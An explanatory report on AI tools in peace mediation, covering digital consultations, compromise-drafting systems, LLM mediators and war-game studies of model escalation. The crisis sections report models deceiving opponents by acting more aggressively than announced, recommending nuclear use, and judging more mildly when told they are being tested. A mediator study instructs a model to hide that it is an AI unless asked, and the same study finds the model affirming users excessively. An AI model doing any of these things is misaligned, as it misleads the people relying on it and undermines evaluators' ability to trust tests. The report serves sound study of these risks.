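A draft that suits both delegations can still fail if the public rejects it. Mediators have traditionally consulted people through visits and town meetings, which are slow to arrange and can be dangerous to attend during a war. Since 2020, UN envoys and peace organisations have also used software to question hundreds of people at once. Researchers have also built language models that turn a group's opinions into a compromise statement.

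### How a digital consultation works

The organiser recruits participants and asks them an open question, such as what would have to change before they could return home. Each participant writes an answer and then rates a selection of other people's answers. Software groups the opinions, and the organiser tells the mediator where people agree and disagree. According to CMI (2026), the UN has run live sessions with up to about 1,000 people at a time in Yemen, Libya and Sudan, on a commercial platform called Remesh.

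The ratings show how many people share an opinion, which written answers alone do not. But if 1,000 people each write one answer, it would take a million ratings for everyone to rate every answer. If each person rates 20 answers, the organiser has 2 percent of those ratings, and software can estimate the rest by assuming that people who have agreed so far will keep agreeing. A result such as "72 percent agree" may therefore be partly a prediction. The estimates are least reliable for people with unusual views, because few others rate answers the way they do.

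An overall figure can also hide disagreement in one region. Suppose 900 participants come from the west and 100 from the south, and 78 percent of the westerners but only 18 percent of the southerners accept a proposal. Overall acceptance is 72 percent, and a mediator who sees only that figure may put forward a plan that the south will resist. The simplest protection is to ask for every result broken down by region, sex and political side.

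### A thousand Libyans at a time

The UN mission in Libya, UNSMIL, held its first large digital dialogue in October 2020, a two-hour session with about 1,000 people aged 18 to 30. The vast majority agreed that the conflict had no military solution. When asked what would happen if the current efforts failed, participants most often answered "war". UNSMIL's *ASRSG Williams conducts digital dialogue with 1000 Libyans* (2021) describes a later session, in which 76 percent wanted national elections on 24 December 2021 and 69 percent wanted a single interim government first.

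Libyans at home and abroad could register on a website for at least one of these dialogues, as Libya Herald's *UNSMIL launches Libyan Political Dialogue Forum interactive platform* (2020) reported. Open registration favours people who are online, follow politics and trust the UN enough to sign up. UNSMIL's accounts of the two sessions give no breakdown by sex, but women had particular reason to avoid political discussion online. In ICIP's *Stephanie Williams, former Special Adviser to the United Nations Secretary-General for Libya*, the envoy who led the talks recalls that women taking part became the main targets of online abuse. Libya Herald's *Libyans fear obstructive status quo, want elections, end of transition* (2021) warned readers that the published summary was UNSMIL's own and contained no criticism of the UN, which Libyans often attack on social media.

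Wählisch and Kufus (2025), who have both worked on such dialogues, report in *Leveraging AI in peace processes* that Williams took the results to the parties and included them in her briefings to the UN Security Council. It is harder to show that the results changed a decision, since the negotiators had chosen the December election date two months before 76 percent of participants endorsed it. The negotiators picked an interim government in February 2021, but the election never took place. Public support gave Williams an argument against politicians who were stalling, but it could not force them to hold a vote.

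UNSMIL consulted Libyans again in 2026, during six months of talks called the Structured Dialogue, and this time it published more about who answered. Its *Have Your Say Public Survey Results* (2026) shows that women made up 15 percent of the 5,964 people who answered an online survey, but half of the 1,500 people a computer chose at random for a telephone survey. University graduates made up 78 percent of the online group and 42 percent of the telephone group.

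A skew of this size can change a result. If 70 percent of men and 40 percent of women supported a proposal, a sample with 15 percent women would show 65.5 percent support, while a sample with equal numbers of men and women would show 55 percent. An analyst can correct the balance by giving each woman's answer more weight, but the correction fails if the few women who answered think differently from those who didn't.

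UNSMIL's *Structured Dialogue* (2026) nevertheless opens with what "Libyans are calling for", citing 82 percent support for removing corrupt officials and human rights abusers from power and 90 percent for elections. Both figures come from the online survey. In the telephone survey, 92 percent of people in the east felt safe in their daily lives, compared with 84 percent in the south and 62 percent in the west. The published average of 79 percent matches the three regions' unweighted mean, although most Libyans live in the west.

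The mission presented an earlier survey, with about 1,000 responses, when the talks opened in December. It says the later results helped inform all four working groups in the talks. A reader could test that claim by comparing the groups' drafts from before and after they saw the results.

### Young party members in Yemen

The UN envoy's office for Yemen, OSESGY, had used the same technology a few months before the first Libyan session. It found more than 500 participants through Yemeni and international organisations, according to its *UN Special Envoy's office for Yemen concludes first online mass consultations* (2020). Between 30 and 35 percent were women, and 57 percent lived inside Yemen, mostly in three cities. Ninety-nine percent of participants called paying civil servants' salaries important and urgent. The envoy, Martin Griffiths, acknowledged that the consultation was limited in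 reach and representation. One participant, Muna Luqman, told OSESGY that the consultation was a good step and that Yemenis were frustrated with a peace process designed as a deal between two parties.

CMI tried a slower method between January and March 2025. *AI-Facilitated Youth Consultation in Yemen* (Kufus, 2026) describes a WhatsApp chatbot that showed 150 young people a vision for Yemen in 2040 that senior party representatives had already agreed on, then asked ten open questions about it. Participants could answer by text or voice whenever they had a connection, and about 60 percent of the answers were voice messages. Software transcribed these, translated everything into English and sorted the answers into themes with the open-source program Talk to the City. Unlike the people in the Remesh sessions, participants did not rate each other's answers.

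The 150 participants gave answers averaging 250 words, for a total of up to 375,000 words, or about 25 hours of reading. The program reduced this to 1,742 arguments under seven main themes, each linked to the quotations behind it. It also found three questions that split the participants almost evenly, such as whether national reconciliation was still possible. A multiple-choice survey might have missed these splits if its designers had not thought to ask about them.

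Seventy-seven percent of the participants viewed the vision favourably. This is weak evidence of what other young Yemenis think, because the parties' own contacts nominated the participants, whose leaders had helped to write it. Kufus, who works for CMI, says that the selection probably favoured people with political connections, and that the format shut out rural people with poor internet connections. CMI (2026) adds that high data costs exclude displaced people too. CMI sent the findings to the participants and to the party representatives, who were meant to use them in planning policy. Kufus doesn't identify any policy that changed as a result.

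The research most critical of these methods comes from outside the organisations that run them. For *Critical Evaluation of AI-Powered Digital Dialogue Tools in Peacemaking*, Altiok interviewed people who had taken part in the UN dialogues in Libya and Yemen. His preliminary findings, presented in 2023, were that the dialogues worsened the effects of unequal internet access, created new privacy concerns and broke the principle of doing no harm.

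### Lost objections and mistranslated terms

Of the Yemeni participants, 8.7 percent, or 13 people, were mainly negative about the vision. Their criticism was mostly about whether Yemen should remain one state or the south should become independent. A one-paragraph summary could accurately report broad support without mentioning them, but people in Yemen have taken up arms for southern independence. A mediator needs to know how many people object, how strongly they object, and what they could do about it.

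Reading some of the original answers is a quick way to catch an omission. A checker who reads 20 of the 150 participants' answers, chosen at random, has about an 86 percent chance of finding at least one from the 13 critics, and reading 50 raises the chance above 99 percent. The checker can then look for that objection in the summary. It also helps to ask people from each political side whether they recognise their own view in the text, because a summary can include an objection and still make it sound trivial.

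Translation errors are harder to notice because the result usually reads well. CMI's staff checked the themes by hand and found that the software sometimes confused federalism with decentralisation. A federal constitution guarantees the regions their powers, whereas a central government can take back powers it has only decentralised. A mediator who reads "decentralisation" where a southerner said "federalism" may therefore propose the arrangement that the southerner fears. Some translations also lost the particular resonance that certain political terms have in Yemeni Arabic, and staff corrected them later.

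A second translator can turn the English back into Arabic without seeing the original, and any term that comes back changed needs attention. For the most disputed words, it is safer to keep the original beside the translation. A translation program can also remove an ambiguity that made agreement possible, by picking one meaning without flagging the choice. The English text of UN Security Council Resolution 242, adopted in 1967, calls for Israeli withdrawal "from territories occupied" in that year's war, and diplomats have argued ever since about whether this means all of them. The French version reads more naturally as all of them.

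The language of a question can also affect the facts a model gives. Wählisch and Kufus cite research in which GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, gave casualty figures for Israeli airstrikes that were on average 34 percent lower when asked in Hebrew than in Arabic. Newer models may do better, and a mediator can check by asking the same question in both sides' languages and comparing the answers.

### How the Habermas Machine writes a group statement

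Writing a compromise text, unlike summarizing opinions, requires predicting what people would accept. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a system that drafts compromise texts and predicts how people will react to them. They named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who wrote about how free discussion can lead to agreement.

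Members of a small group each write their opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age. One language model drafts several possible group statements. A second model uses each member's written opinion to predict how that member would rank the drafts. The system uses the predicted rankings to simulate an election and shows the group the winning draft. The members criticise it, and the system repeats the process with their criticisms to produce a revised statement.

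Suppose the system has drafted statements A, B and C for a group of five, and predicts these rankings:

| | Ana and Ben | Carl and Dina | Eve |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | C | B |
| Second | B | B | A |
| Third | C | A | C |

B wins an election that compares the drafts in pairs, because three of the five voters prefer it to A and three prefer it to C. Only Eve ranks B first, but nobody ranks it last. If Eve preferred A to B, A would win by three to two, even though Carl and Dina rank A last.

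More than 5,700 people in Britain took part in the research. In one experiment with 439 people, the researchers picked one member of each group at random to act as mediator and write statements for the others. The others preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56 percent of the time. Outside judges also rated the machine's statements as clearer and fairer. After the discussions, agreement within the groups rose by about eight percentage points, roughly the effect of four people in a hundred changing sides on an evenly divided question. The revised statements took account of the minority's criticisms while keeping to the majority's position. The human mediators were amateurs, so the comparison doesn't show how the machine would do against a professional.

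*Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment with similar methods, in which ChatGPT 4.0 was the most effective of the models tested at bringing participants' opinions into line with the proposals it had generated. This success is ambiguous, because a model could achieve it by persuading people instead of writing proposals that reflected what they already wanted.

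The test closest to a real war involved about 140 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, who worked on joint statements between April and July 2024 using language models and Remesh-style rating. According to WAPOR's *Webinar* (2026), an announcement of a talk by Remesh's co-founder Andrew Konya, at least 84 percent of participants on each side agreed with the resulting statements, which included demands to world leaders. That is a high level of agreement for that year, but all the participants already worked for peace, and none could commit a government or an armed group.

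### British volunteers and parties at war

British volunteers lose nothing by accepting a statement about the voting age that they dislike, but a commander who accepts the wrong clause may lose a town or be killed by his own side. Volunteers also speak only for themselves, while a negotiator has to persuade followers who took no part in the discussion and have not read the other side's reasons.

The volunteers had little reason to mislead the Habermas Machine, but parties to a war would soon learn that strong criticism changes the next draft. They would then exaggerate their objections, for the same reason that they misstate their points in a fair-division procedure. The machine cannot check whether an objection is sincere, and it does not check facts.

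The voting rule is also wrong for peace talks. If Carl and Dina are the armed group's delegates, a statement that passes three votes to two against their opposition can't serve as an agreement, because their side has to consent. The Israeli and Palestinian statements met a more suitable standard, which was high agreement within each side. But even when a text meets that standard, its wording doesn't give either side a reason to believe that the other will keep its promises.

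A tool like this may be more useful for smaller jobs. It could help factions within one delegation agree on a common position before the talks, since they share a goal and can correct the draft in private. It could also draft several versions of a preamble for the mediator.

### Language models as mediators

Bergen and Kraus tested whether a language model can do part of a mediator's work. They built a system based on GPT-4o for pre-mediation, the private conversation in which a mediator helps one party prepare. Mediators often skip this step for lack of time. In the study, published in June 2026, they asked 38 students to imagine a dispute with two flatmates about chores, quiet hours and guests. Twenty talked with the system for eight to ten minutes, and 18 talked with a professional mediator.

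Trust in the mediator rose by similar amounts in both groups, from 2.80 to 3.47 on a five-point scale with the AI and from 3.09 to 3.73 with the human mediators. The AI was also better at estimating what the students wanted, with a typical error of 0.61 points, compared with 0.95 for the humans. But 36.6 percent of the AI's messages affirmed what the student had said, compared with 18.9 percent of the humans' messages. Students who talked to the AI rated the disputed issues as slightly more important afterwards, while those who talked to a human rated them as less important. A party whose views are often affirmed may enter the talks less willing to compromise.

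In a second study with 22 students, Bergen and Kraus told the model to affirm less and to challenge vague answers. The share of affirming messages fell to 16.8 percent. Trust still rose, from 3.00 to 3.41, but in such a small group the rise could be due to chance. Students rated their trust and the issues' importance in questionnaires just before and just after the conversation, and no negotiation followed. The instructions also told the model to introduce itself as the mediator and to disclose that it was an AI only if asked. A UN envoy who concealed the use of AI from an armed group in this way could permanently lose the group's trust.

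Mediators also have to judge when to speak. *CC-MEDIATION* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on ten-turn conversations in which two people from different countries fell out over a cultural difference. Each model had to name the turn at which a mediator should step in. The correct turn was always between the third and the eighth, so choosing randomly among those six turns would be right about 17 percent of the time. The models were right between 11 and 36 percent of the time, and two of them did worse than chance. Five of the six models usually chose a turn that was too early, whatever the conversation contained. Asking the models to reason step by step made five of them less accurate.

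These results probably understate current models' abilities, because all six models tested date from 2024 or early 2025. It is also debatable whether stepping in "too early" is an error, since a good human mediator may well do so before an argument breaks out. When Lee and colleagues trained three of the smaller models on similar conversations, the models' accuracy rose to between 92 and 98 percent. However, a language model had written all the conversations and had been instructed to start each quarrel at a chosen turn, so the trained models may have learned to recognise the effect of that instruction. People in real disputes often switch languages, fall silent or stay polite while furious, and the English-only test covers little of this.

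The same study measured whether a model's intervention moved a speaker towards accepting the other person's culture as equally valid. That aim suits disputes caused by misunderstanding, but armies fighting over territory may already understand each other. Li, Alnaibari and colleagues (2025), in *From Moderation to Mediation*, tested twelve models on quarrels from Reddit and had another model grade them. All twelve scored between 7.8 and 8.4 out of 10. A small language model played the angry users, and even these simulated users disagreed almost as much after the mediation, although their language became calmer.

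### Confidential positions in outside services

Aid workers who negotiate with commanders and officials for access to civilians in war zones have asked for more modest help. Zilin Ma and colleagues interviewed 13 experienced humanitarian negotiators for *Using Large Language Models for Humanitarian Frontline Negotiation* (2024). The negotiators wanted help analysing case files and thinking of new options. Their main concerns were confidentiality and bias in the models.

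The researchers also used ChatGPT to fill in three standard planning tools for two real cases. The first tool separates the facts and norms that the sides agree on from those they dispute. The second is for working out the reasons and values behind the other side's stated position, and the third maps who has influence over whom. The results were promising enough to use in planning, provided that negotiators checked them.

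Models have improved a great deal since then, but mediators again raised the worry about confidentiality at the CSIS workshop. Professional rules are still at an early stage. Wählisch and Kufus reported in 2025 that CMI was writing an AI code of conduct for peace practitioners, and *AI in peacebuilding and mediation* (Giovanardi, 2025) describes a workshop on responsible use at that year's Geneva Peace Week.

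Suppose a mediator in the oilfield talks tells a public chatbot that the armed group would settle for 34 percent, and asks it for a persuasive opening paragraph. That figure is now on a company's servers, where a hacker or an employee might see it, or a court might order its release. If the government learns the figure, it has no reason to offer more, and the mediator may never find out why its position hardened.

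Even a careful project can involve many services. The Yemen consultation exchanged messages through WhatsApp and the messaging company Twilio, transcribed speech with an OpenAI model, and stored answers in a Google database. WhatsApp encrypts messages in transit, but the receiving system has to read them. CMI collected no names and limited access to a few staff, but it kept the original recordings, which could identify people by their voices.

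Before using a tool, a mediation team can list every company that will receive the text and ask how long each one keeps it. If the team runs an open model on its own computers, most of those companies never receive the text, though someone could still steal a laptop. The team can also store a fake document containing a harmless invented detail in the system, and treat any appearance of that detail elsewhere as a sign of a leak. For drafting, the simplest precaution is to leave secrets out of the prompt. A model can word a revenue clause just as well if the mediator types "X percent" and fills in the number by hand.

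## Asking a language model for advice in a crisis

When a ceasefire starts to collapse overnight, an official who uses a language model for summaries and drafts may also ask it how to respond to the shelling. The model will readily answer, and the answer will usually sound reasonable. Researchers test models on simulated crises because nobody can rerun a real crisis without the model's advice and compare the results.

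### How a simulated crisis works

The game's designer describes a situation and gives each player a role, such as the president of a country whose border post has come under fire. The players choose from a list of permitted moves, which may range from withdrawal to all-out attack. A program calculates how the moves affect territory and forces, displays the results to the players, and starts the next turn. At the end, it declares a winner or reports how far the conflict escalated.

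The scoring rule can determine the result. Suppose two players fight over ten villages, each worth 10 points. If deaths don't affect the score, a player that wants to win should attack whenever it can capture a village. If each death subtracts a point and an attack kills 30 people, the same player should not attack. A report that a model attacked in 80 percent of games therefore means little unless it also gives the scoring rule.

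In other studies, researchers ask the model only one question. They can repeat it thousands of times, but the model never has to respond to the results of its earlier choices.

In the 2024 study *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had language models run invented countries. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and with no reliable pattern, and a few games ended in nuclear use. The same year, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a crisis scenario between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when details of the scenario changed. The models tested are now obsolete, but newer studies follow these two in examining how far models escalate and how easily their choices change.

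### Three models in a nuclear standoff

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played each of the others six times and itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

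On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options.

| Type of option | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Concessions | 8 | Propose a ceasefire; pull back 50 km; surrender |
| Status quo | 1 | Return all forces to their positions before the crisis |
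| Diplomatic, economic and conventional pressure | 11 | Recall an ambassador; launch a full-scale assault |
| Nuclear threats and limited nuclear use | 9 | Move nuclear weapons forward; strike a military target; threaten cities |
| Full nuclear war | 1 | Attack the capital and population centres |

No model ever chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest action any of them took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they chose 45 times, or in 6.9 percent of moves. Payne concludes that the models sometimes reduced the violence but never accommodated the other side. A mediator would probably count a return to the starting positions as a real step back, so saying that the models never backed down would overstate the result.

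The rules explain some of this. Each turn, the side that chose the more forceful action gained territory, and it gained more when the gap between the two actions was bigger. A large enough lead ended the game. So a player who proposed a ceasefire while the other side kept shelling lost territory, and the rules gave the two sides no way to sign an agreement. The scenarios also encouraged players to use force. One included a warning that allies would reconsider their commitments if the player backed down, and another included a warning that failing to strike first meant certain destruction.

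GPT-5.2, Claude and Gemini played under the same rules but behaved differently. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a dispute over the loyalty of allies, the game ran for 40 turns, and neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. In the same scenario, Claude and Gemini threatened cities within 16 turns.

### What happened in 95 percent of games

Accounts of the study differ on what its best-known figure, 95 percent, measures. King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), uses it for threats in the headline but also quotes Payne giving it for tactical nuclear use. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, give 95 percent for both.

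Payne reports that at least one side made nuclear signals in every game, and both sides did so in 95 percent of games. Tactical nuclear strikes, meaning strikes with smaller weapons on military targets, also occurred in 95 percent of games, or 20 of the 21. The exception was GPT-5.2's long game against itself.

The second figure probably overstates actual nuclear use somewhat. It counts every game in which a player chose a tactical strike or any option higher on the list, and two of those higher options are threats to destroy cities. The paper mentions three occasions when a player made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If all three happened in games with no actual strike, models used nuclear weapons in 17 games, or 81 percent. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* puts tactical use at about 75 percent, which the paper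 does not support.

Full nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, by the fourth turn of the scenario in which players were told to strike first or be destroyed. The other two wars came from a rule that simulates accidents. Whenever a player made a nuclear move, there was a 5 to 15 percent chance that the program would replace it with a move up to three steps higher. The program raised GPT-5.2's final warning to full war in one game, and did the same to its series of tactical strikes in the other. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that both games ended at once, so GPT-5.2 had no chance to explain that it had not meant to go so far.

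Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of nuclear moves. Payne's short summary of the study, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), presents this figure as the response to tactical strikes, but in the paper it also covers alerts and threats. For moves at the level of a tactical strike or above, the paper gives 18 percent in one place and 14 percent in another. Both sides in these games were models, so these figures are not evidence of how a human leader would respond.

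### Deadlines and deception

GPT-5.2's behavior changed most between games with and without a deadline. Without a deadline, it reached the level of a tactical strike 17 percent of the time and lost all four of its matches against other models. With a deadline, it reached that level every time and won six of eight. Payne suggests that training gave the model a high threshold for escalation, which the prospect of certain defeat could overcome. He also acknowledges that the games with deadlines had different storylines, some about national survival, so the deadline may not have caused the whole change.

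Mediators often set deadlines to force a decision, as the American hosts did at Dayton. If a model's advice does become more aggressive as a deadline approaches, a delegation could test the model for weeks, find its advice moderate, and then get more aggressive advice on the last night of the talks.

The models also misled one another. At low levels of conflict, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time. At middle levels, where nuclear threats begin, 70 percent of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced. Its opponents could see this record and still failed to adjust. Payne told Axios that the models were "very savvy" at saying one thing and doing another (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026).

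Deception works better in this game than it would in a peace process, because the game was short and the program's reminders of a serious betrayal faded by about 15 percent a turn. A government that follows advice to deceive may gain a town, but then nobody may believe its next offer or trust the mediator who carried the false assurance.

### The same question, asked five times

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have committed in some form to keeping people in control of nuclear use, so a model is more likely to influence a crisis by helping to write the list of options that a minister reads. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a task closer to this kind of advice. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios based on research into past crises, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied which real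 country was making the decision and sometimes added sentences that raised the pressure. Eight models answered every version five times, producing about 380,000 answers.

In the escalation scenarios, a model had to recommend one of five actions: no escalation, a threat of conventional force, use of conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. There was no correct answer. The share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Almost all of these answers recommended a threat, and no model recommended nuclear use in 2 percent or more of its answers.

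These rates look very different from 95 percent, partly because they are shares of answers, while the 95 percent is a share of games. Suppose each of two players has a 10 percent chance of making a nuclear move on any turn. A game of 16 turns, about the average length in Payne's study, gives them 32 chances, so the probability of at least one nuclear move is 1 − 0.9³², or about 97 percent. A model that seldom recommends a nuclear threat could still recommend one in nearly every long crisis if officials kept asking.

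The answers also varied between runs, even though only the order of the options changed. All five runs agreed for only 43 percent of escalation prompts. Agreement ranged from 25 percent for DeepSeek to 72 percent for Gemini. For 24 percent of the prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. For 11 percent, it recommended a nuclear option in at least one run and no escalation in another.

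Agreement among all five runs is a strict standard. If a model has an 80 percent chance of recommending a conventional threat and a 20 percent chance of recommending a nuclear one, all five runs will agree only about a third of the time, even though the model clearly favors the conventional threat. But an official who asks this model once has a one in five chance of receiving the nuclear recommendation, and cannot know that the model usually recommends something milder. A proper test therefore needs repeated runs.

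A user can often reduce the variation by changing a setting that controls how random each answer is. This makes the model's advice more consistent but no better founded. Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers.

### Advice for North Korea and for the United States

How often the models recommended a nuclear option depended heavily on which country they were advising, even though the scenarios were otherwise identical. On average, they did so in 31 percent of answers for North Korea, 20 percent for Pakistan and 10 percent for the United States, the lowest of the nine nuclear-armed states. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often to North Korea, while Claude recommended them more often to France and Pakistan.

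Some of this may be sound strategic reasoning. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, so an adviser who knew its policy might recommend a threat sooner. In a sample the researchers read closely, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. But a model may also have learned a country's reputation from news and fiction. Jensen and colleagues point out that their study's design cannot separate the two explanations.

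A mediator faces the same uncertainty when asking a model how one of the parties is likely to react. If the answer overstates that party's aggression, the mediator may advise the other side to prepare for an attack, which may alarm the first party. The mediator can repeat the question with the parties' names swapped and ask which facts justify any difference between the answers. If the model can cite only a party's general reputation, the mediator should disregard the difference.

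Extra sentences had smaller effects. Some versions added that the country's survival was in danger and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. This raised the share of nuclear recommendations by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 points each for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The other five models showed no clear change.

The benchmark also covered arms control, where the models could only choose to cooperate or refuse. Most real agreements involve cooperation with conditions, such as limits on weapons in exchange for inspections, so a test without that option can make a model seem more hostile to compromise than it is. GLM and Gemini chose to refuse cooperation in about 70 percent of their answers. When the researchers repeated a small sample of questions with "none of the above" as an extra choice, the models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers and proposed cooperation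 with conditions each time.

### When the language changes

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested whether models give the same advice in different languages. Nine models advised a country in the last round of a contest over a fictional resource. The country had nuclear weapons, its opponent had none, and a launch would win the game with no retaliation. The prompt stated that the country's leaders expected to win and did not mention civilians or morality. In one version, the country was already far ahead and would win without launching. Each model played this version 30 times in each language.

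| Share of runs with a launch when already winning | English | Japanese | French | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 53% | 13% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 79% | 85% | 68% | 82% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 97% | 100% | 93% |

Switching to Japanese made two of these models much more restrained and had little effect on the others. Switching to French had opposite effects on Claude Sonnet and Gemini Pro. A user therefore cannot make a model safe just by changing the language, although the paper's title playfully suggests otherwise.

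A further experiment tested whether the language of the prompt or of the reasoning mattered more. Each prompt included an instruction for Claude Sonnet to write all its analysis in a particular language. Given an English prompt, it launched in 93 percent of runs when it reasoned in English and 37 percent when it reasoned in Japanese. With a Japanese prompt and English reasoning, it launched in 80 percent, so the language of the reasoning had the larger effect.

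Without the instruction to think and write in English, Claude Sonnet launched in 40 percent of English runs. Adding the instruction more than doubled that rate, which should worry anyone who writes prompts, because the model would presumably have used English anyway.

When Claude Sonnet reasoned in Japanese, its output often included the moral consequences of a launch, which were not in the prompt. Touchent suggests that Japanese text associates nuclear weapons more strongly with their victims, and points to the many Japanese words for people and objects that survived the atomic bombings. This is plausible, but nobody outside the AI companies can inspect the training data to check.

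Peace talks usually involve at least two languages. Parties who ask the same model in different languages may get different facts, as research on casualty figures in Hebrew and Arabic has indicated. They may also get different advice. Each side could then honestly report that a neutral program's answers supported its position.

### When the model knows it is being tested

Someone checking a model's judgement may first tell it that it is being tested. Chupilkin (2026) measured the effect of this in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*. Alignment means that an AI system acts in accordance with human goals and values. Twenty models played a leader deciding whether to start a war and rated their willingness from 0 to 100. Each scenario set five factors to high or low: the chance of success, public support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost. Each model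 rated all 32 combinations ten times.

Half of the prompts began with an extra sentence, "You are tested for alignment with human values". This sentence lowered the average willingness to start a war from 20.7 to 7.3, with a fall in all 20 models. The chance of success had the largest effect on 17 models without the sentence, while civilian deaths had the largest effect on 12 with it. This was mainly because the models gave less weight to success and public support. The weight they gave to civilian deaths showed no clear overall increase.

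A model could reasonably interpret the sentence as an instruction to give more weight to human values, so the result does not show that the models were hiding their real views. Even so, if an agency announces its test in this way, the model will give calmer advice during the test than it later gives staff.

Adding the sentence to every prompt could make a model's advice less useful. With the sentence added, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's average fell from 26.8 to 0.06, and the model rejected nearly every war regardless of the facts. Many people would welcome that answer, but it doesn't help an official compare one danger with another.

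### Pressure, law and communication

The way a user describes a dispute can also affect the answer. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026) simulated the dispute over American attempts to gain control of Greenland, part of the Kingdom of Denmark. Eight models played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in 3,604 games. All eight escalated more when the scenario presented American coercion as a real possibility. When the prompt instead stressed Greenland's right to self-determination and the rules of international law that no state may set aside, escalation returned almost to its original level.

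The legal result comes from English prompts only, and the researchers lacked the budget to complete their design. The result suggests that if a defence ministry described a dispute to a model in terms of threats, and a foreign ministry described the same dispute to the same model in terms of law, each could receive advice that confirmed what it already thought. It does not show that citing the law would restrain a real government.

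How much communication a game allows may also matter. Payne's game allowed very little, since each side learned what the other had announced only after both had moved. Games that leave out private messages and third parties omit much of what mediators do, so they could make peaceful outcomes look harder to reach.

### How much weight the results deserve

High rates of escalation in these studies are poor estimates of how often a model would recommend escalation in real use, because a model that launches a nuclear weapon in a game might not recommend launching one to an official. Touchent presented the task as a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. People also take risks in games that they would not take in office.

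Companies have replaced all three models in Payne's tournament, and 21 games were too few to establish how any of them usually behaved. But Chupilkin's experiment included much newer models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and one added sentence still changed every model's judgement.

The evidence that language models give unstable advice is stronger than the evidence that they give aggressive advice. Invented stakes and forced choices can raise or lower escalation across an entire study. They are less likely to explain why answers within a study differ when only the country's name, the language or a single sentence changes, because both versions have the same artificial features. Different researchers have found such differences with different tasks and models. The size of the effect varies widely, and some models hardly react to a given change, so a result for one model cannot be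 assumed to hold for another.

Human advisers are inconsistent too. They respond to deadlines, loaded wording and a country's reputation, and Jensen and colleagues did not give their scenarios to human experts for comparison. A group of tired officials might agree with one another no more often than five runs of a model do. A minister can ask an adviser why their advice has changed since yesterday, but a model asked the same question will produce a fluent explanation that may have little to do with the actual cause.

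None of these experiments measured whether people make worse decisions after reading a model's advice. Officials might dismiss a reckless suggestion immediately, or they might come to see an extreme option as normal because the model keeps listing it. Until someone tests this, officials have good reason not to act on a single recommendation. If small changes to the question reverse the advice, the model has no firm basis for it.

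### Simulations for practice

In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Leo Keay argues that a simulation can be useful even if its advice is unfit to follow. He gives a model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from earlier war games, then runs the same crisis hundreds of times under varying conditions. He uses the runs to explore how a conflict might develop and does not claim to predict how it will.

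In his simulations of wars involving the United States, China and, in one case, Russia, a side usually turned to nuclear weapons when it was about to lose a regional war, well before its own survival was at stake. Nuclear use usually stayed limited, and most games ended in stalemate, a pause or hard bargaining. Exercises with human players led him to similar conclusions about when nuclear use was most likely. This agreement gives the simulations some support, but less than it seems to, because the model had lessons from war games among its materials and may have repeated what people had already concluded.

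Payne also sees simulation as a powerful tool, provided that researchers first establish where models do and do not reason like people. That comparison is difficult for nuclear war, because no crisis between great powers has ended in nuclear use. It should be easier for ceasefires, many of which have failed in well-documented ways.

Suppose a mediation team is worried about a truce that has to last through the harvest. It asks a language model to play the government, the armed group and a small breakaway faction, and runs the simulation 100 times. In 12 of the runs, the truce collapses after the faction seizes a fuel convoy, which nobody on the team had considered. The team calls its field office and learns that the faction does have men near the road. It then arranges an escort and agrees with both sides on whom to call if a convoy disappears.

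The team acted because the field office confirmed the danger. It should not conclude from the games that the convoy has a 12 percent chance of being seized, since a differently worded scenario might have produced a seizure in 40 games or in none. Variation between runs is a serious fault in an adviser, but it is useful here because it brings up more possibilities. Using several models will widen the range, since 1,000 games with one model may repeat the same few ideas.

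Simulations can also train people. Staff can write down their own response to an incident before they see the model's, then discuss why the two differ. If they see the model's response first, they may just adjust it slightly. A trainer can also make one fact in the briefing false and see who asks for confirmation. In Payne's first-strike scenario, Claude began one game cautiously because the intelligence about an imminent attack had significant gaps. Officials need to be similarly cautious about gaps in intelligence, since some past warnings of attack have been false.

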